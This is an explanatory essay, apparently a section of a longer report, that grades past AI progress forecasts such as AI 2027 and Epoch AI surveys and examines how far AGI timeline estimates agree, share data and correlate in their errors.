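Todd blames two mistakes. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also misjudged how scores rise. If a score tends to double in a given time, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, so a small gain on a hard test can be a sign of large gains to come.

Company leaders were the only group that Todd found mostly too optimistic, and then only slightly. What they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. Their record looks much worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which follows 12 prominent predictions. Four of the five that had come due by August had failed, including predictions by Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and by Dario Amodei that it would write 90% of code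 by then. But five predictions picked for their prominence are a poor sample, and the two sources use different standards. A prediction that comes true a year late is a failure by the ledger's standard but only slightly optimistic by Todd's.

Forecasts of AI's progress in 2025 were too low on some measures and accurate or too high on others. Epoch AI reports the predictions of 421 people, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were too low on a cybersecurity test (forecast 62%, result 82%) and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults (forecast 88%, result 81%). Their largest error was on the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which they expected to be $16 billion and which reached $30.4 billion.

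### A scenario that ran too fast

AI 2027, published in April 2025, mostly erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario's numbers with what happened and estimated that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario's progress takes about 18 months.

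The average hides large differences. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue exceeded the prediction, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 66% of the pace on the chart that accompanied the scenario, but the chart contained an error. The time horizon grew at 104% of the pace that the group's model actually implied.

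By August the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%, depending on which measures it counted and how it averaged them. Faster progress probably explains part of the rise, but the group had also dropped its predictions for mid-2025 tests from the calculation, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, where progress had been slow. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which had not happened.

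The group is grading its own work, but it published its predictions and scores in detail, so others can check them. Todd also ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts, even though it predicted faster progress overall than occurred. The grade applies to the scenario, not to its authors' median dates, which were later. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the group's model gave December 2028.

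### What a short-range score is worth

Telling a good forecaster from a lucky one takes many questions. Suppose two forecasters each give a set of events a 70% chance, and 70% of the first forecaster's events happen but only 60% of the second's. Distinguishing the two forecasters with reasonable confidence takes roughly a hundred independent questions, and questions about AI are rarely independent.

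If the tournament's four AI results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But the rapid improvement of language models contributed to all four. If that improvement made them happen together, the chance could have been as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities. The superforecasters may therefore have made one large mistake instead of four. The same applies to the forecasts for 2026, because the faster progress that began in 2024 raised mathematics scores, programming scores and time horizons together.

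Forecasters can also agree about next year's test scores and still disagree about AGI. For example, Epoch AI says Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil have very different dates for AGI largely because they disagree about how much can be learned from test scores. Consistent with this, Epoch AI found that people with early and late dates for HLMI predicted 2025 about equally well. In the tournament, people's accuracy on short-range questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on the long-term risks to humanity.

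When forecasts have repeatedly been too late, forecasters still have reason to expect progress sooner, unless they have already adjusted. Cotra's March guess shows that forecasters can adjust too far. The AI Futures Project made its model more cautious, and then progress in November was faster than it expected. Wider ranges would help both forecasters who predict progress too early and those who predict it too late. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini asked people for ranges that they were 90% sure contained the answer. On one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no answer could have fallen within more than half of them.

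The results favour forecasting by extending measured trends over a year or two. In the tournament, neither individual forecasters nor the median of everyone's forecasts beat a simple rule that continued the current trend, though the median was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. The rule had an advantage because many questions were about things that change slowly.

With AI, a forecaster also has to decide which trend to continue. Starting from the five hours of Claude Opus 4.5, a year of growth at METR's three doubling times from January 2026 gives 18 hours with the trend since 2019, about 34 with the trend since 2023 and about 86 with the trend since 2024. The November figure of about 40 hours was closest to what the trend since 2023 gives, but nothing in the January data showed that it would be.

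Nobody has been able to score any method's prediction of when AGI will arrive. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030, and one is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

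## How far the estimates agree, and why

Nobody can score these forecasts yet, so people often check whether the forecasts agree with each other. If several methods give the same years, a mistake in one of them matters less. But agreement only helps if the methods predict the same event and are unlikely to share the same mistakes.

The table lists the main methods in rough order of their latest dates. The last column shows how far each of those dates is from the end of 2026.

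| Method | Event | Made in | Central date | Latest revision | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of AI speeding up AI research (Kokotajlo's settings) | Superhuman AI Researcher | August 2026 | End of 2028 | 2027 (November 2026) | Years |
| Trend in METR's time horizon | AI completes half of year-long software tasks | November 2026 | Mid-2028 to early 2030 | — | Years |
| Score on ten human abilities (Khoja) | Score above 95% | 2025 | End of 2028 | — | Years |
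| Metaculus | One system passes several tests, including robotics | 2020 | About 2070 | April 2030 (December 2026) | Years |
| Computing power compared with the brain (Cotra) | Transformative AI | 2020 | 2052 | 2030 for AGI (inputs corrected in 2025) | Years |
| Samotsvety's forecasters | AI passes a hard Turing test | 2023 | 2041 to 2043 | — | Decades |
| Revenue and the cost of running AI (Erdil) | Full automation of remote work | 2025 | About 2045 | — | Decades |
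| Curve of world output (Roodman) | Economic growth explodes | 2020 | 2047 | 2047 (2026) | Decades |
| Survey of AI authors | HLMI | 2016 | 2061 | 2047 (2023) | Decades |
| Expert panel | Most panelists agree that AGI exists, if they ever do before 2100 | 2026 | 2050 | — | Decades |
| Survey of AI authors | Full automation of labor | 2016 | 2136 | 2116 (2023) | Nearly a century |
| Base rate for ambitious research (Davidson) | AGI | 2021 | After 2100 | 2396, counting only years (2026) | Centuries |
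| Share of the distance covered (Hanson's experts) | Human level in the expert's own field | 2012–2017 | 2392 | — | Centuries |

No two rows have exactly the same target. Most of the dates in the next few years are for AI research, software or test scores, which are narrower targets than AGI. Dates based on AI's recent progress have mostly become earlier, while Roodman's has stayed at 2047 and Davidson's becomes later with every year that passes without AGI.

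### Ten forecasts in 2023

In 2023, Epoch AI reviewed five forecasts from explicit models and five from people's judgment. The models' median dates ranged from 2052 to beyond the year 3000, while the judgments' medians all fell between 2039 and 2060. The staff's favourite model, Cotra's comparison with the brain, had a median of 2052. Their favourite base-rate method, Davidson's, had a median after 2100, and their favourite judgment, Samotsvety's, had a median of 2043.

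The staff weighted each forecast by how much they trusted it. The weighted average of the models had a median of 2089, and the weighted average of the judgments had a median of 2045. The models' median depends heavily on the weights, which varied a lot between staff members. One gave 76% of the weight to Cotra's model and 15% to Davidson's, while another gave them 42% and 50%. Cotra's model gives a 78% chance by 2100, and Davidson's gives 20%. Weighting the two equally gives 49%, which puts the median just after 2100, about half a century later than the median of Cotra's model alone.

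The judgments agreed more closely than the models did, but they also had more in common. Cotra derived her personal forecast, one of the five judgments, from her own model, which the review also included. Karnofsky also drew on several of the models for his date of 2060. Epoch AI thought that most of the judgments probably relied on recent progress in machine learning and on trends in research inputs. The ten forecasts were therefore not all independent.

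### RAND's case for convergence

In a 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues compared expert surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models, and found that all three had moved towards earlier dates. They describe these methods as independent and say the consistent shift "strengthens the signal". They rate the direction of movement as a robust signal but specific dates as a weak one.

However, the same report gives reasons to doubt that the methods are independent. It says compute-based forecasting has "few independent models and modelers", and that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can correlate their errors. It also cites an "independent European policy assessment", which found that AGI could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040 or earlier, but that assessment reviewed the same evidence and was also published by RAND.

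A shared change of direction is also weaker evidence than it seems, because ChatGPT and its successors surprised survey respondents, Metaculus users and modelers alike. The progress since 2022 is strong evidence that AI is advancing faster than most people had expected, but it should be counted only once, even though several groups changed their estimates in response.

### What the forecasts share

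Many of the forecasts use the same data. Epoch AI supplies much of the data on training compute and has also built its own forecasting models. METR's time horizon is even more central to recent forecasts. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, and all four reasons it listed concerned the time horizon. One was that Kokotajlo and Lifland had shortened their estimates of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. In November, the group's biggest source was METR's report on Anthropic.

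An error by METR would therefore affect many forecast dates. If its figures for how long tasks take people were consistently wrong, for example, every forecast that starts from its time horizons would inherit the error, however different the later calculations are.

The same few people also worked on several of the methods. Cotra made the comparison with the brain and now works at METR. Davidson wrote the base-rate calculation, a study of explosive growth and a model of AI speeding up research. In November, Lifland and colleagues used another of Davidson's models as one reason for expecting a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Lifland also co-led Samotsvety, according to 80,000 Hours. Matthew Barnett opened the main Metaculus question on AGI and later helped write Epoch AI's Direct Approach.

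Forecasters who know each other can still disagree. Cotra, Davidson and Roodman all did their studies for Open Philanthropy, and their central dates ranged from 2047 to after 2100. A more direct problem is that forecasters use each other's opinions as evidence. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated how quickly AI's help to programmers was growing. Anthropic's staff surveys suggested that the gain doubled about every 3.5 months, but Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt. Deferring to well-informed colleagues is sensible, but it makes any later agreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland less informative.

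Spending by AI companies does not independently confirm the estimates. Sarma and colleagues treat the more than $300 billion a year that large technology companies invest in AI infrastructure as an implicit forecast, but they point out that the biggest spenders often make the boldest predictions. This spending also pays for the computing power that compute-based models extrapolate. Forecasts that attract investment can help to bring about what they predict, so a shared forecast can turn out right even if the forecasters did not reach it independently. Gordon Moore said his prediction about computer chips became self-fulfilling because manufacturers feared falling behind if they did not keep up with it.

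### Room to choose the answer

Most models also have inputs that nobody can measure well, so a forecaster can adjust them until the date looks reasonable. The simple formula for the Automated Coder is an example. Its authors' own discussion contains inputs that give dates more than two years apart:

| Speed-up today | Doubling time of the gain | Speed-up needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (reported by Anthropic's staff) | 3.5 months | 20 | May 2027 |
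| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 5 months | 20 | May 2028 |
| 1.2 (top of the range in METR's study) | 5 months | 32 (median in the full model) | August 2029 |

Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Lifland had already seen those of the simple version when he set his own values. The full model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. Halstead, the third author, thought this was too confident and lowered it to 60%. This was a reasonable allowance for unknown obstacles, but it makes the final figure partly a judgment about what a sensible forecast looks like.

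The group's experience also shows that agreement between estimates can be weak evidence that they are right. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in August because three versions of the model gave similar dates, but METR's findings made all three out of date within three months.

### How much six estimates are worth

A standard formula shows how much information is lost when estimates share errors. Suppose there are n equally accurate estimates of the same date, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. If r is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if r is 1, they are identical. Averaging the estimates is then as useful as averaging this many independent ones:

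n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Six estimates with a correlation of 0.6 count as

6 / (1 + 5 × 0.6) = 6 / 4 = 1.5

If each estimate is typically wrong by ten years, the average of six independent estimates is typically wrong by about four years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6 with each other, the average is typically wrong by about eight years, which is not much better than a single estimate.

Adding more estimates of the same kind hardly helps. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, a hundred estimates are equivalent to 1.66 independent ones, and adding more can never raise that above 1.67. One estimate whose errors were unrelated to theirs would help far more, raising the equivalent number for the original six from 1.5 to 2.5 if the forecaster weighted it properly. A method that uses none of the usual data is therefore valuable, as long as it is about as accurate as the rest.

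The figure of 0.6 is only an example, since nobody can measure the correlation between errors in AGI dates before AGI arrives. Short-range forecasts suggest that it is well above zero, because Todd found that almost every group underestimated AI progress over the same 18 months. Correlated errors are a reason to widen the range of dates in both directions, but not in themselves a reason to expect AGI later than forecast, since the shared error in Todd's case made forecasts too late.

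### Why the dates still differ

Forecasters have much in common but still disagree by decades, and sometimes by centuries, partly because they are predicting different things. For example, the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor are 69 years apart.

People also disagree when they answer the same question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that differences between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. For one question, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave it about 81% and another quarter 30%. AI solved one of these problems in 2026.

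The largest gaps between estimates depend mainly on whether a method counts AI's visible progress as evidence. In Epoch AI's review, all three models based on historical patterns had medians after 2100, while the two based on specific technologies had medians of 2052 and 2064. One of the three counted major AI discoveries since 1945, assumed they would continue at a steady rate, and had a median after the year 3000. A method like this gives almost the same estimate whether current AI can barely write a sentence or can do a week of programming.

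Hanson's experts did consider progress in their own fields, but his calculation assumed that its average pace over 20 years would continue. Roodman's curve ignores AI, yet it gives 2047 because it assumes growth keeps accelerating. Methods that ignore AI's recent progress therefore give dates centuries away mainly when they also assume a roughly steady pace. These methods would give much the same dates if recent progress had been fast, so the distant dates are not evidence that it has been slow.

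**Years or decades.** Among people who count recent progress, much of the disagreement is about how far AI will speed up AI research. Erdil expected little acceleration until AI had automated much of the economy, while Lifland and colleagues think it is already substantial. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey asking eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how much progress might accelerate, because specialists still disagreed about what their measurements implied.

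Modelling this effect does not explain the whole gap, because extending recent progress in a straight line also gives a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. It is also uncertain whether progress in software and research will carry over to the rest of cognitive work. Doubt about this may partly explain why the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect AGI 20 years after AI can do eight-hour software tasks.

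Sarma and colleagues write that the central disagreement in the field is arguably whether existing methods will be enough for AGI if companies keep adding computing power and data. People who think so tend to expect AGI by the early 2030s. Those who think it needs specific design improvements tend to say the mid-2030s or 2040s, and those who think deep learning has fundamental limits say the 2050s or later. Measurements of AI's software performance cannot settle this, because both sides expect those scores to keep rising.

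Estimates can also differ by decades instead of years if one forecaster dates the technology itself and another dates its economic effects, which could lag as electricity's did. The expert panel's definition mixes the two, since it requires a system on public sale. Asking every forecaster when the technology will first exist would remove this part of the disagreement, but they could still differ about whether an AI that can do a programmer's job will soon be able to do everyone else's.
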